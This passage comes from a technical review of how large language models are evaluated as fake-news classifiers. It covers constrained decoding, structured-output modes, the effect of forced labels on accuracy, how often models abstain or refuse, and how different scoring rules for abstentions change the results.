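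The option with the highest first-token probability can differ from the one the model chooses in writing. Wang and colleagues found that the two differed on 66.2% of survey questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, a small model from 2023, partly because it often refused to answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they differed on 13.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the small model refused to give a written answer to any of the questions about moral scenarios. Comparing first-token probabilities still produced an answer to each of them, so anyone using that method alone would not have known about the refusals.

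*Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers also changed less than first-token choices when researchers altered the questions. The models tested are now old, and even among them the larger ones gave inconsistent answers less often. But training a model to follow instructions can make its first token extremely predictable. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school maths problems, and forcing a less likely opening hardly affected whether the final answer was right. If such a model gave "I" the same probability at the start of its verdict, "fake" and "real" would share at most 0.5% of the probability, and the label would depend on differences within that small remainder. In models that reason before answering, the first token also comes before the reasoning that should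 determine the verdict.

### Blocking every other token

Constrained decoding lets the model write its answer but controls which tokens it can use. Software first turns the permitted outputs into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next at any point. At each step the model computes its logits as usual, and the software masks every forbidden token, which sets its probability to zero. It then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula, which becomes the following when the model gives no reasoning first:

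$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})=\frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_C]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s\in V_C}P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the next token, $s_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $V_C$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at this point. The bold term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability that the unconstrained model gives to the allowed tokens. When every label is a single token, $Z_t$ equals the probability mass on answer choices.

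In the example, $Z$ is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30:

| Next token | Free | Masked and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 0 |
| "fake" | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| "real" | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 0 |

The masked decoder returns "fake" with a probability of 0.60, the same rate as the retry loop. For a second article, the unconstrained model might give "fake" 0.594, "real" 0.396 and everything else 0.01. Masking again gives 0.60 and 0.40, although the model would have abstained on the first article and almost never on the second. The difference shows only in $Z$, which is 0.30 for the first article and 0.99 for the second, and the software normally discards $Z$.

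Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower a model's expected accuracy if the prompt, the required format and any reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. Masking divides the probability of the correct answer by $Z$ or, for an answer of several tokens, by the product of the $Z_t$. No $Z$ is greater than 1, so that probability cannot fall. If the first article is fake, the chance of a correct verdict from random sampling rises from 0.18 to 0.60.

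But the division also raises the chance of a wrong verdict. If the article is real, the chance that the model calls it fake rises from 0.18 to 0.60. The theorem doesn't account for this because abstentions and wrong verdicts both score zero. It also doesn't apply to items with no correct label, such as the LIAR fragment "On banning earmarks". Whether demanding a bare label makes verdicts worse in practice is a separate question, since most such demands also change the prompt or remove the reasoning.

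Masking can also select a less probable label when labels have several tokens, because it works one token at a time. Suppose the labels are "true" and "not true", and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.20 and "not" 0.30 as the first token. After "not", it gives "true" 0.40 and "enough", which would begin the abstention "not enough evidence", 0.60. A greedy decoder picks "not", but the mask then blocks "enough", so the output becomes "not true". The full label "not true" has a probability of only 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, less than the 0.20 for "true", so comparing whole labels would have given the opposite verdict. Single-token labels that start differently avoid this problem.

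### Structured-output modes

Most users of commercial models supply a JSON schema instead of writing a grammar. The schema describes the fields that an answer must contain, and the vendor's software enforces it. For fake-news detection, the schema might require one field named "verdict" and list "real" and "fake" as its only values. The model must then choose one of the two, whereas a field that accepted any text would also allow "cannot verify". According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, Gemini also has an output type for choosing from a fixed list without JSON.

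The guarantees have exceptions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises that a model won't produce a value outside the list, but OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* exempts refusals and answers that break off early. OpenAI reports refusals in a separate field. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes similar exceptions for Claude. Claude's refusals take precedence over the schema and arrive with the status code of a successful request, so a program has to check the stated reason for stopping. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee capitalisation, so a strict parser could reject "Fake" when the schema lists "fake".

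Both companies make these exceptions for safety refusals, not for doubts about the facts, so a model that would otherwise have written "I cannot verify this" must pick one of the listed values. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may make things up when the input doesn't fit it. It suggests telling the model what to return in such cases, and its schemas can allow an empty value. A schema for fake-news detection could similarly include a third value, "unsure".

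A structured-output mode may change the prompt as well as the decoding. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction that explains the required format. If that instruction makes the model more likely to start with a label, some evidence of abstention is lost before the grammar blocks any token. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final answer, so the model can still reason beforehand and perhaps express doubt there.

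Constrained decoding can also be slow. Galeone and colleagues found that constrained answers to maths problems took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unconstrained ones, although a one-word verdict needs far fewer tokens than a maths solution. Anthropic says that the first request with a new schema is delayed, and that it stores the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

Anyone running an open model can save $Z$, the total probability on the allowed labels, before the mask is applied, with little extra computation. A low $Z$ means the model would probably have written something other than a label. A high $Z$ is less informative, because a model trained to follow format instructions may put nearly all its probability on "real" and "fake" even when it has no basis for choosing between them. With a closed model that doesn't reveal its probabilities, the evaluator can rerun a sample of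 the items without the schema, using the same written instructions, and count the answers that are not labels.

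## Does demanding a bare label make the verdict worse?

An instruction such as "Respond with ONLY one word" asks for a format and also stops the model from reasoning in writing before it gives a label. Constrained decoding adds a third change by using software to enforce the format. Any of the three could lower accuracy, and an experiment that changes two of them together can't show which one caused the drop.

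Forcing a model to output one of the allowed labels seems mostly harmless when the prompt already names them. Asking for a specific format lowers some models' accuracy by several points on hard problems, and preventing them from reasoning before they answer can lower it far more. But nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, so the results may not hold for fake-news detection.

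Written reasoning can affect the label only if it comes first, because a language model computes each token from the text so far. A model that has written out three steps of a calculation can use them in the fourth. If "fake" is the first token, the model has no written steps to use, and an explanation it adds afterward can justify the label but not change it.

### The losses that started the dispute

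Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free-text answers with answers in JSON and two similar formats. They used five models, all now outdated, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. One of the reasoning tasks was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In one of the classification tasks, the model had to decide whether an invented sentence about sport was plausible, which is the closest of the seven to labelling news. The JSON answers had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and here the team only requested the format, without enforcing it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over several wordings of the prompt:

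| Model | Maths, free text | Maths, JSON | Sport, free text | Sport, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 67.2 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 77.8 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

Three of the five models did much worse at maths in JSON, but none lost more than 3.4 points on the sport sentences.

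Some of the maths losses came from parsing errors rather than worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause, which seems right for GPT-3.5, because the parser failed on only 0.1% of its JSON maths answers. But it failed on 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's, which nearly matches that model's 63-point drop. When the team asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0%, so it could evidently still do the maths.

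The order of the fields explains another large drop in accuracy. GPT-3.5 solved 56.7% of puzzles that required joining the last letters of several words when it answered in free text, but only 1.8% in OpenAI's JSON mode, which guaranteed valid JSON but not the order of the fields. Every JSON-mode response put the answer before the reason, so the low score mostly reflects the lack of reasoning beforehand rather than the JSON itself.

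Asking for a specific format sometimes hurt classification too. On a stereotype-recognition task, Llama 3 8B scored 65.3% with free-text answers but 39.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. In JSON mode, which enforces the format, it scored 74.6%, higher than with free text.

### Separating the request from the decoder

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. It compared answers given freely, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding. Six open models of up to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models were tested on competition maths, graduate-level science questions with four options, logic puzzles and writing. On the three reasoning tasks, requesting a format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing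 it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. The drop was statistically significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those it was already present without enforcement.

The required formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, so this loss did not come from demanding a bare label. Asking for a format seems to have made the models reason differently, and usually more briefly. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

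With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points when Lee's group requested a format, and 8.0 when they also enforced it. With reasoning on, formatted and free answers differed by only about a point on average on each task. Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average from the request. Asking for a format therefore does not inevitably lower scores, though four small or fast models are limited evidence about other commercial models.

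Only 7 of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect on the science questions, the task most like choosing a label. But with just 198 questions, the test could easily have missed a loss of a few points.

### When enforcement cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding does no harm under fair conditions. Their proof, described in the previous section, keeps the prompt, format and reasoning the same, assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer, and counts an answer as correct only if the parser can read it.

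Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on school maths, last-letter puzzles and, for some of the models, problems from the 2026 AIME, a maths competition. With the prompt and format fixed, enforcing the format matched or beat free decoding. Lee and colleagues measured a 1.6-point loss from enforcement, perhaps because they scored unreadable answers differently. They searched those answers for the solution and gave credit if it was right, whereas Nguyen and colleagues marked them wrong.

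When asked to solve school maths problems in JSON, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% without enforcement of the format and 90.9% with it. Without enforcement, the parser could read only 62.6% of the answers, but about 91% of those were correct (56.7 / 62.6). Enforcement made more answers readable, but there is no sign that it improved the model's maths.

A second difference is that the proof holds the reasoning fixed, whereas a grammar for a whole JSON or XML answer also restricts the tokens in the reasoning field. Nguyen's group accept that masking the reasoning could help or hurt. In experiments by Lee's group, it sometimes hurt badly. GPT-5.4 nano scored 88.9% on competition maths in free text. It lost 2.7 points when asked for XML, but 59.4 when software enforced the XML, and it often wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Enforcing JSON did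 not cause this. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars.

Enforcement can also go wrong when the prompt does not mention the format. Galeone and colleagues gave three small models school maths problems without asking for JSON, then forced the output into JSON. Gemma 2 9B solved 80.4% of the problems in free text, but under the constraint only 15.3% of its answers were both right and valid, and more than half of its outputs were exact duplicates. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 85.1% to 32.8%. A strict JSON parser would have given both models 0% for their free-text answers, so by that measure enforcement still helped. A report that constrained decoding "improves accuracy" can therefore depend on how correct answers in the wrong format were scored.

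These hazards mostly disappear with a bare label, because there is no reasoning field to mask and the prompt normally names both labels. If each label is a single token and decoding is greedy, masking can change only outputs that weren't already valid labels. A valid label that was the most probable token overall is still the most probable after the disallowed tokens are masked.

Nguyen's group ran one test of this kind, on film reviews from the site IMDb, with a prompt that asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative":

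| Model | Free decoding | Restricted to the two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 94.8% |

This result should carry over to "real" and "fake" for items the model would have labelled anyway, but it doesn't cover items on which the model would have abstained. A film review nearly always contains enough information to judge whether the writer liked the film, but a news item often doesn't contain enough to judge whether it is true. The test also didn't measure the effect of reasoning, since both versions required an immediate answer.

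### Does reasoning first help with fake news?

Direct evidence from fake-news detection is thin. Maggini and colleagues compared their plain zero-shot prompt with a chain-of-thought prompt, meaning one that tells the model to reason step by step before it gives the label. The table shows F1 with the plain prompt, then with reasoning:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
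| FakeNewsNet headlines | 0.364 → 0.377 | 0.551 → 0.623 | 0.328 → 0.491 |
| Fake.br | 0.240 → 0.280 | 0.304 → 0.315 | 0.263 → 0.277 |
| Spanish Fake News Corpus | 0.208 → 0.161 | 0.144 → 0.167 | 0.469 → 0.147 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, but the Spanish and Brazilian results are almost worthless as evidence. The models did far worse than guessing on both, and if the parser swapped the labels, a higher score would mean a worse classifier. The gains on the English headlines are more believable. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on them rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, but about 74% of the headlines are true, so labelling them all true would have scored higher.

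The prompt was also a poor test of reasoning in general. It took the models through a fixed checklist of vague sourcing, emotional language, authenticity, framing, intended audience and completeness. Most of these steps concern how the item is written rather than whether it is true. One step is to "verify data", but a closed-book model can only compare the data with what it learned in training. The prompt also requires an explanation of every step while stating that "the output is only one label", which is confusing, particularly for a small model.

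The much stronger results for Qwen3-32B don't settle the matter, because Dell'Oglio and colleagues had switched its reasoning mode off. Reasoning might have raised its scores, but we can't tell from that experiment by how much or on which datasets. Running the same model on the same items with reasoning on and off would show the effect. *MisSpans* (2026) tests three sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, but on locating false passages within fake news rather than labelling whole items.

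Written reasoning probably helps less with judging news than with maths. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can work through it in written steps. A closed-book model judging a news item more often lacks evidence, which reasoning can't supply. If a story claims that an actor filed for divorce yesterday, thinking for longer won't reveal whether the actor did.

Some items do take several steps to judge, though. For Trump's claim that GDP growth is never below zero, a model could list the recessions of recent decades, note that output shrank in them, and conclude that "never" is wrong. Writing out these steps could help a model that has learned the history but wouldn't connect it with the claim if it had to answer immediately. Written reasoning could also help with statements that contain several claims or depend on arithmetic.

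Reasoning before the label could equally make a verdict worse. In the rationales Lai collected, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 often treated an unverifiable claim about a celebrity's private life as a sign of fake news. Writing out that argument before choosing a label might lead a model to classify a true story as fake. Testing this would require measuring the false-positive rate with and without reasoning, since a gain in average F1 could hide a rise in false positives.

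### Reasoning first, label second

Users can get both free reasoning and a label that software can read by splitting the task into two calls. Tam's group tested this method under the name NL-to-Format ("NL" stands for natural language). In the first call, the model answers in ordinary prose. In the second, a model converts that answer into the required format. For fake news, the first prompt would give the item and ask for an assessment, without mentioning a one-word answer. The second would supply the assessment and ask which label it supports, with constrained decoding limiting the output to "real" or "fake".

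In the reasoning tests by Lee and colleagues, using two calls instead of requesting a formatted answer in one raised the open models' accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in only 2. Switching on the models' reasoning mode instead produced 43 significant gains and 11 significant losses, so it was less dependable, although its average gain was larger. The second call takes extra time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. It can also introduce errors, and Tam's group saw slightly lower scores for Llama 3 8B after conversion.

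A single call can achieve the same result if the software applies the mask only at the end. In InWriting, a version that Nguyen's group tested, the model reasons freely until it produces the token that would normally end its answer. The software then applies the mask, and the model writes its final answer in the required format. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. On school maths, Llama 3 8B scored 77.8% this way, against 71.8% when it had to reason inside a JSON field, with the format enforced in both cases. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was only 2 points, 93.9% against 91.9%.

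The simplest option is a JSON schema with a "reason" field before the "verdict" field, if the software keeps them in that order. It may be somewhat less accurate than free prose, but the model still generates its reasoning before the label.

None of these methods removes the problem of forced labels. If the first call ends with "I cannot verify this without a source", the constrained second call will still return "real" or "fake", and that label will count toward the score like any other verdict. But the evaluator will have a written record of the abstention, which they would not have if the prompt had asked for a label immediately.

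## How often do models answer outside the label set, and why?

When a prompt requires a bare label, many recent models comply on more than 99% of calls, though a few fail on a fifth or more. When the prompt allows "no verdict", or simply asks whether a claim is true, models leave from about 10% to more than 60% of claims without a verdict. These totals also combine very different events, such as network timeouts and well-founded doubts, because the parser finds no label in either case.

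### Seven causes

Suppose a program sends Trump's GDP statement to a model and gets no usable label back. Any of these could have happened (the outputs are invented):

| Cause | What the program receives | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the facts | "I can't verify this figure" | Record an abstention, then find evidence or ask a person |
| Event after the training data ends | "I have no data for last quarter" | Record an abstention, then use retrieval or a newer model |
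| Policy refusal | "I can't help with this content" | Record a refusal, then try other wording or another model |
| Explanation around or instead of the label | "FALSE. Growth has often been negative" | Repair the parser or the prompt |
| Third verdict | "Partly true" | Apply a mapping fixed in advance, or add a label |
| Truncation | Reasoning that stops mid-sentence | Raise the token limit and rerun |
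| API failure | An error message, or nothing | Send the same request again |

Only the first three are abstentions. "Partly true" is a verdict outside the label set, and the long answer contains a valid label, "FALSE".

Some abstentions go away when the model gets evidence. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), where models could answer "unclear", accuracy reached 97% to 100% once the prompt included the right document. Evidence would not help in other cases, because the text makes no claim to check. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models an Italian item that translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". All five returned "no verdict", which seems right, but the fact-checkers had labelled the item "mostly true", so a forced "true" would have scored as correct.

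A table of parsing errors can lump policy refusals together with stray explanations. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) had models judge behaviour as "good" or "bad", and both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 13B often gave answers that the parser couldn't use. Claude refused on ethical grounds, but only in response to some of several similar prompts. Llama mostly wrote long explanations containing both words. A better parser could recover many of Llama's verdicts, but Claude's refusals contained no verdict to recover.

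Retrying a refusal with a different model produces a label, but the label comes from that other model. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models whether Reddit comments spread misinformation, corrected it or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five comments as sensitive. An older Claude Sonnet labelled all five, so the comments could evidently be classified and the obstacle was the newer model's policy.

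Truncation is mainly a risk for models that reason before answering. *TIPS* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise ambiguous questions, counts unfinished reasoning, empty answers and self-contradictory answers as invalid. The 64-token limit that Dell'Oglio's group used would cut off most written arguments. Harder items probably produce longer arguments, so truncation may affect them more often.

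API failures are more likely to be random, but they can inflate the apparent rate of out-of-label answers. Lee, Tian and colleagues needed 1,800 labels from each commercial model and made 2,874 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, 3,052 to Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 and 1,930 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra calls include those repeated because of rate limits as well as unusable labels, so they don't show how often a model ignored the instructions. Haiku needed 290 extra calls when the prompt offered three labels and 784 when it offered six, which could reflect the longer list or a busier server.

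### Reported rates

The figures below come from quite different tasks. Chalehchaleh and colleagues and Saju and colleagues asked models to judge the truth of statements. Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) did the same with 1,000 claims submitted to their fact-checking company. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked models about 5,000 claims in ordinary language, with questions such as "Is this true?". Vajjala and Shimangaud's tests did not involve news.

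| Study | Model | Answers the prompt asked for | What the study counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalehchaleh and colleagues, 2026 | Phi-4 14B | "TRUE" or "FALSE" only | Statements with any invalid answer in 15 | 7.18% |
| Same | Five others, including GPT-4.1 Mini | Same | Same | Under 0.01% |
| Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One of the listed labels | Policy refusals per call | 5 in 900 |
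| Same | Three Llama 3 models | Same | Unmappable answers per call | Under 0.5% |
| Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025 | Small open models from 2024 | A label without explanation | Answers with added explanation | Up to 10% |
| Jordanov and colleagues, 2026 | Five frontier models | A grade on a five-point scale | Claims without a usable verdict from all five | 0.3% |
| Saju and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | "True", "false" or "no verdict" | "No verdict" per claim | 43.02% |
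| Same | Mixtral 8x7B | Same | Same | 36.68% |
| Same | Llama 3.1 70B | Same | Same | 25.57% |
| Same | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same | Same | 16.57% |
| Same | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | Same | 10.36% |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | Mostly free text | Answers without a definite verdict | Over 60% |
| Same | Llama 2 7B | Same | Same | As low as 12% |

The 7.18% for Phi-4 is not a rate per call. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each statement five times with each of three versions of the speaker's job title, and excluded it if even one of the 15 answers was invalid. If every excluded statement had exactly one bad answer, the rate per call would be 7.18% / 15, or 0.48%. If all 15 were bad each time, it would be the full 7.18%. Should every call fail independently with the same probability $p$, then

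$$1-(1-p)^{15}=0.0718$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.5%. Phi-4 may therefore have been no worse per call than the Llama models that Lee, Tian and colleagues tested. The exclusions still cost it about 590 of 8,243 statements. For the other five models, 0.01% of 8,243 is less than one statement, so they presumably lost none.

Phi-4 also gave many unusable answers in the good-or-bad judgments, so it may be prone to them. But a model family's record on one task is a poor predictor of its record on another. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), where the models received evidence with each claim, a Qwen model had an invalid answer in at most 0.19% of observations, each of which combined several answers. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes-or-no judgments, the parser couldn't read 28.4% of Qwen3 30B's answers, 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's, and only 4 of DeepSeek V4 Flash's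 8,190.

Small changes in the requested format also affect how often models give invalid answers. The Llama model in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* gave invalid answers in 2.36% of observations on scientific claims when it answered in codes and 14.89% when it wrote out the labels. On one of the two other datasets, codes produced more invalid answers than labels (13.97% against 8.16%). Since neither format is reliably better, a short trial on the actual items is a better guide than a published rate.

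Saju and colleagues call GPT-4o's 43% a refusal rate, but it measures permitted abstentions, because their prompt told the model to use "no verdict" if it couldn't reach one. Explicit refusals are far rarer, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) found them in 0.44% of GPT-4o's answers across nine languages, 0.06% of GPT-5.4's and none of Gemini 3 Flash's.

Uncheckable claims cannot explain much of the 43% either, because Saju's group had already used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to filter out those that looked unverifiable. Deployment had some effect. On newer claims, a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the group's own server abstained much less often than the same model on a cloud service.

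The highest rate, from Qazi and colleagues, is partly due to strict coding. Their annotators coded any answer with a hedge such as "probably" or "partly" as "other", even though many readers would take "probably false" as a verdict. Most models were also somewhat more definite when asked "Is this true or false?" than when asked "Is this true?". A prompt that cast the model as a professional fact-checker and required JSON produced many more definite verdicts from the small models, but hardly changed the GPT models' answers. All of these models are now old, and nobody has shown that current ones hedge as much.

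### Which items go missing?

Dropping off-label outputs does no harm if the model would have been about as accurate on those items as on the rest. Let $u$ be the share of items without a label, $a_1$ the accuracy on items with one, and $a_0$ the accuracy the model would have had on the missing items if forced to choose. Its accuracy on everything would be $(1-u)a_1+u\,a_0$, so dropping the missing items raises the score by

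$$a_1-\big[(1-u)a_1+u\,a_0\big]=u\,(a_1-a_0)$$

Suppose that $a_1$ is 80% and $a_0$ is 55%, little better than guessing. If 0.5% of the items are missing, the score rises by about a tenth of a point, which is negligible. It rises by 1.8 points at Phi-4's missing rate of 7.18%, and by almost 11 points at GPT-4o's rate of 43%.

Error rates for one class can shift much further than accuracy. A model forced to choose might call 20 of 100 real celebrity stories fake, a false-positive rate of 20%. If it instead abstains on 15 of those 20 because it can't verify them, the rate among the 85 stories it labels is 5/85, or 6%. The abstentions avoid 15 wrong labels, but a report that omits them would make the model look much better at recognising real news than it is.

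Off-label outputs can be concentrated in a few languages. In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues asked three models for English labels on 3,826 test claims in 13 languages. The models had received fine-tuning and evidence, so their failure rates don't carry over to zero-shot prompts. Llama 3.1 8B gave no valid label for 224 claims (5.85%), all in Georgian or Tamil, mostly because it answered in the language of the claim. Mistral Nemo failed on 20.05% of claims, many of them in Arabic, Tamil, Georgian and Hindi, while Qwen 2.5 7B failed on only two claims.

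Georgian and Arabic were also among the languages with the lowest scores, so dropping the failures would remove many of the hardest items. When the model has answered in the wrong language, translating the labels before parsing would be better. Refusals also varied by language. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused none of the English or German questions but 2% of the Zulu ones, although that is only 8 of 400. Saju and colleagues found that "no verdict" rates varied by language too.

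There is some evidence that policy refusals cluster on sensitive subjects, as expected. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models adopt the persona of someone from a particular social group. The models wrongly refused 14.68% of requests to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.37% of requests to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Refusal rates for the offensiveness task ranged from zero for some models to 87% for one. For fake news, this suggests that stories about ethnicity or violence may be missing from the results more often than stories about tax rates. Saju and colleagues don't report "no verdict" rates by topic, but they found no consistent difference in how often models abstained between claims stated as facts and claims expressed as opinions.

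On 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025, GPT-4o's "no verdict" rate rose from 43.02% to 51.6%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.57% to 34.7%. Both models' training data ended before that period, but GPT-4o's figures only weakly support the explanation that the models abstained because they lacked information about recent events. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 53% of the 1,970 claims that depended on events after its cut-off, and on about 48% of the others (calculated by subtraction). It also gave a verdict on 917 claims about events that its training data shouldn't have covered. Neither an abstention nor a confident label is therefore a reliable sign of whether an item is too new for the model.

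Abstentions probably remove more real items than fake ones, though the direct evidence is old and thin. An experiment by DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT was unsure mostly about true headlines. In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, Quelle and Bovet (2023) gave GPT-4 PolitiFact statements without search results and let it answer "uncertain". Its true-or-false verdict was correct for 91.8% of the Pants on Fire statements but only 51.9% of the half-true ones. If models abstain most where they would do worst, they will abstain most on half-true statements, which LIAR's usual two-label version counts as real.

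Evaluators can check for all of these patterns by comparing off-label rates across labels, languages, topics and dates before deciding how to handle the missing items. *AMEL* made a similar comparison across experimental conditions. Of its 84,088 answers, 7.09% were unreadable, and a chi-squared test found that this rate differed significantly between conditions. With that many answers, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. Two of the models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 68% of the unreadable answers.

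## How should answers outside the label set be counted?

No single rule suits every purpose, and the choice of rule can change which of two models scores higher. If the evaluator publishes how many fake items and how many real items received no verdict, readers can apply whichever rule they prefer. They can't do this from an accuracy or macro-F1 figure alone.

In an invented example, two models classify 500 fake and 500 real items. Model A labels everything and gets 400 of each class right, for an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.80. Model B sometimes abstains:

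| | B answers "fake" | B answers "real" | B gives no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 fake items | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 real items | 50 | 300 | 150 |

B gives 100 wrong verdicts, half as many as A, but it also gives 100 fewer right ones. Its score depends on what the evaluator does with the 200 items in the last column:

| Rule for items without a verdict | B's accuracy | B's macro-F1 | Which model scores higher |
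|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 87.5% | 0.873 | B |
| Count them as real | 85% | 0.850 | B |
| Count them as fake | 75% | 0.744 | A |
| Count them as errors (missed items) | 70% | 0.774 | A |
| Count them as the opposite of the correct label | 70% | 0.697 | A |
| Treat "no verdict" as a third class | 70% | 0.516 | A |

### What each rule assumes

Dropping items, as Chalehchaleh and colleagues did, inflates the score if the model would have done worse on them than on the rest. It can also mean that two models are scored on different items. B's 87.5% comes from 800 items and A's 80% from 1,000. On B's 800 items, A's accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 94%, depending on how many of A's 200 mistakes are among the items that B skipped. To deal with this, Qazi and colleagues also compared their models on only the claims that every model had answered.

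Counting the missing items as errors keeps the test set intact, but it is harsh. If B had guessed at random on its 200 missing items, it would have got about 100 right and tied with A at 80%. Vajjala and Shimangaud counted answers with added explanations as errors, so their accuracy figures reflect both classification and adherence to the format. For some of the open models, the difference could be as much as 10 points.

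Counting an abstention as an error is enough to determine accuracy, but not macro-F1. When a model calls a real item fake, it lowers both the recall of "real" and the precision of "fake". An abstention on the same item lowers only the recall of "real", which gives B a macro-F1 of 0.774. If the evaluator instead replaces each abstention with the opposite of the correct label, the abstention also lowers the precision of the wrong label, and B's score falls to 0.697. The lower score is useful as a worst case, though no working classifier could behave this way, since it would have to know the right answer to avoid it.

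Studies often adopt a default class by accident. A short program might label an answer "fake" if it contains that word and "real" otherwise, so that every refusal, timeout and expression of doubt counts as "real". In the example, B's accuracy is 85% if the default is "real" and 75% if it is "fake". The false-positive rate changes far more, from 10% to 40%. A default class is reasonable when it matches what will happen in use. If a website will publish every item that the model doesn't flag, an abstention has the same effect as "real", and the evaluator should count it that way.

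Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Liar*, used another kind of default. They tested early versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three permitted answers, "true", "false" and "unclear". They corrected known variants of these words from a list, then changed any remaining answer to the permitted one with the most similar spelling. This works for typing errors, but "untrue" is closer in spelling to "true" than to "false", so it could be miscounted as "true" if the list doesn't include it.

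Some evaluators avoid the problem by getting a label for every item. Lee, Tian and colleagues retried failed or unusable answers from commercial models up to three times, and filled Claude Sonnet 4.6's five refusals with an older model's labels. Five comments out of 900 can change accuracy by at most 0.6 points. But if A supplied labels for the 200 items that B skipped, a fifth of the verdicts would come from A, and the score would describe the pair rather than B. Retrying B itself avoids this, but the score then includes B's forced guesses along with the verdicts it gave without a retry.

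The last option is to treat "no verdict" as a class of its own, as Mirza's group recommend. This works well in a table of counts but badly in a macro-F1, unless some items in the dataset have "unclear" as their correct label. If every item is labelled real or fake, no answer in the third class can be correct, so its F1 is always zero and the macro-F1 falls by a third. B's macro-F1 falls from 0.774 to 0.516 for this reason alone.

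An evaluator can make this mistake without noticing. According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1 score*, a function in the popular Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, the default is to use every label that appears in either the correct answers or the model's answers. If a program records abstentions as "abstain", that word becomes a third class. Restricting the function's labels to "real" and "fake" brings the score back to 0.774.

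Some studies don't state a rule. Dell'Oglio and colleagues expected models to answer only "Real" or "Fake", but their appendix on prompts doesn't explain how they scored anything else. The omission makes little difference if the three models nearly always complied. If one of them often didn't, its F1 scores could correspond to any row of the table above.

### Bounds, and measures that allow for abstention

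Whatever labels the missing items might have received, the accuracy on the full test set has fixed limits. If $c$ is the number of right verdicts, $m$ the number of items without a verdict and $n$ the total, then

$$\frac{c}{n}\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{c+m}{n}$$

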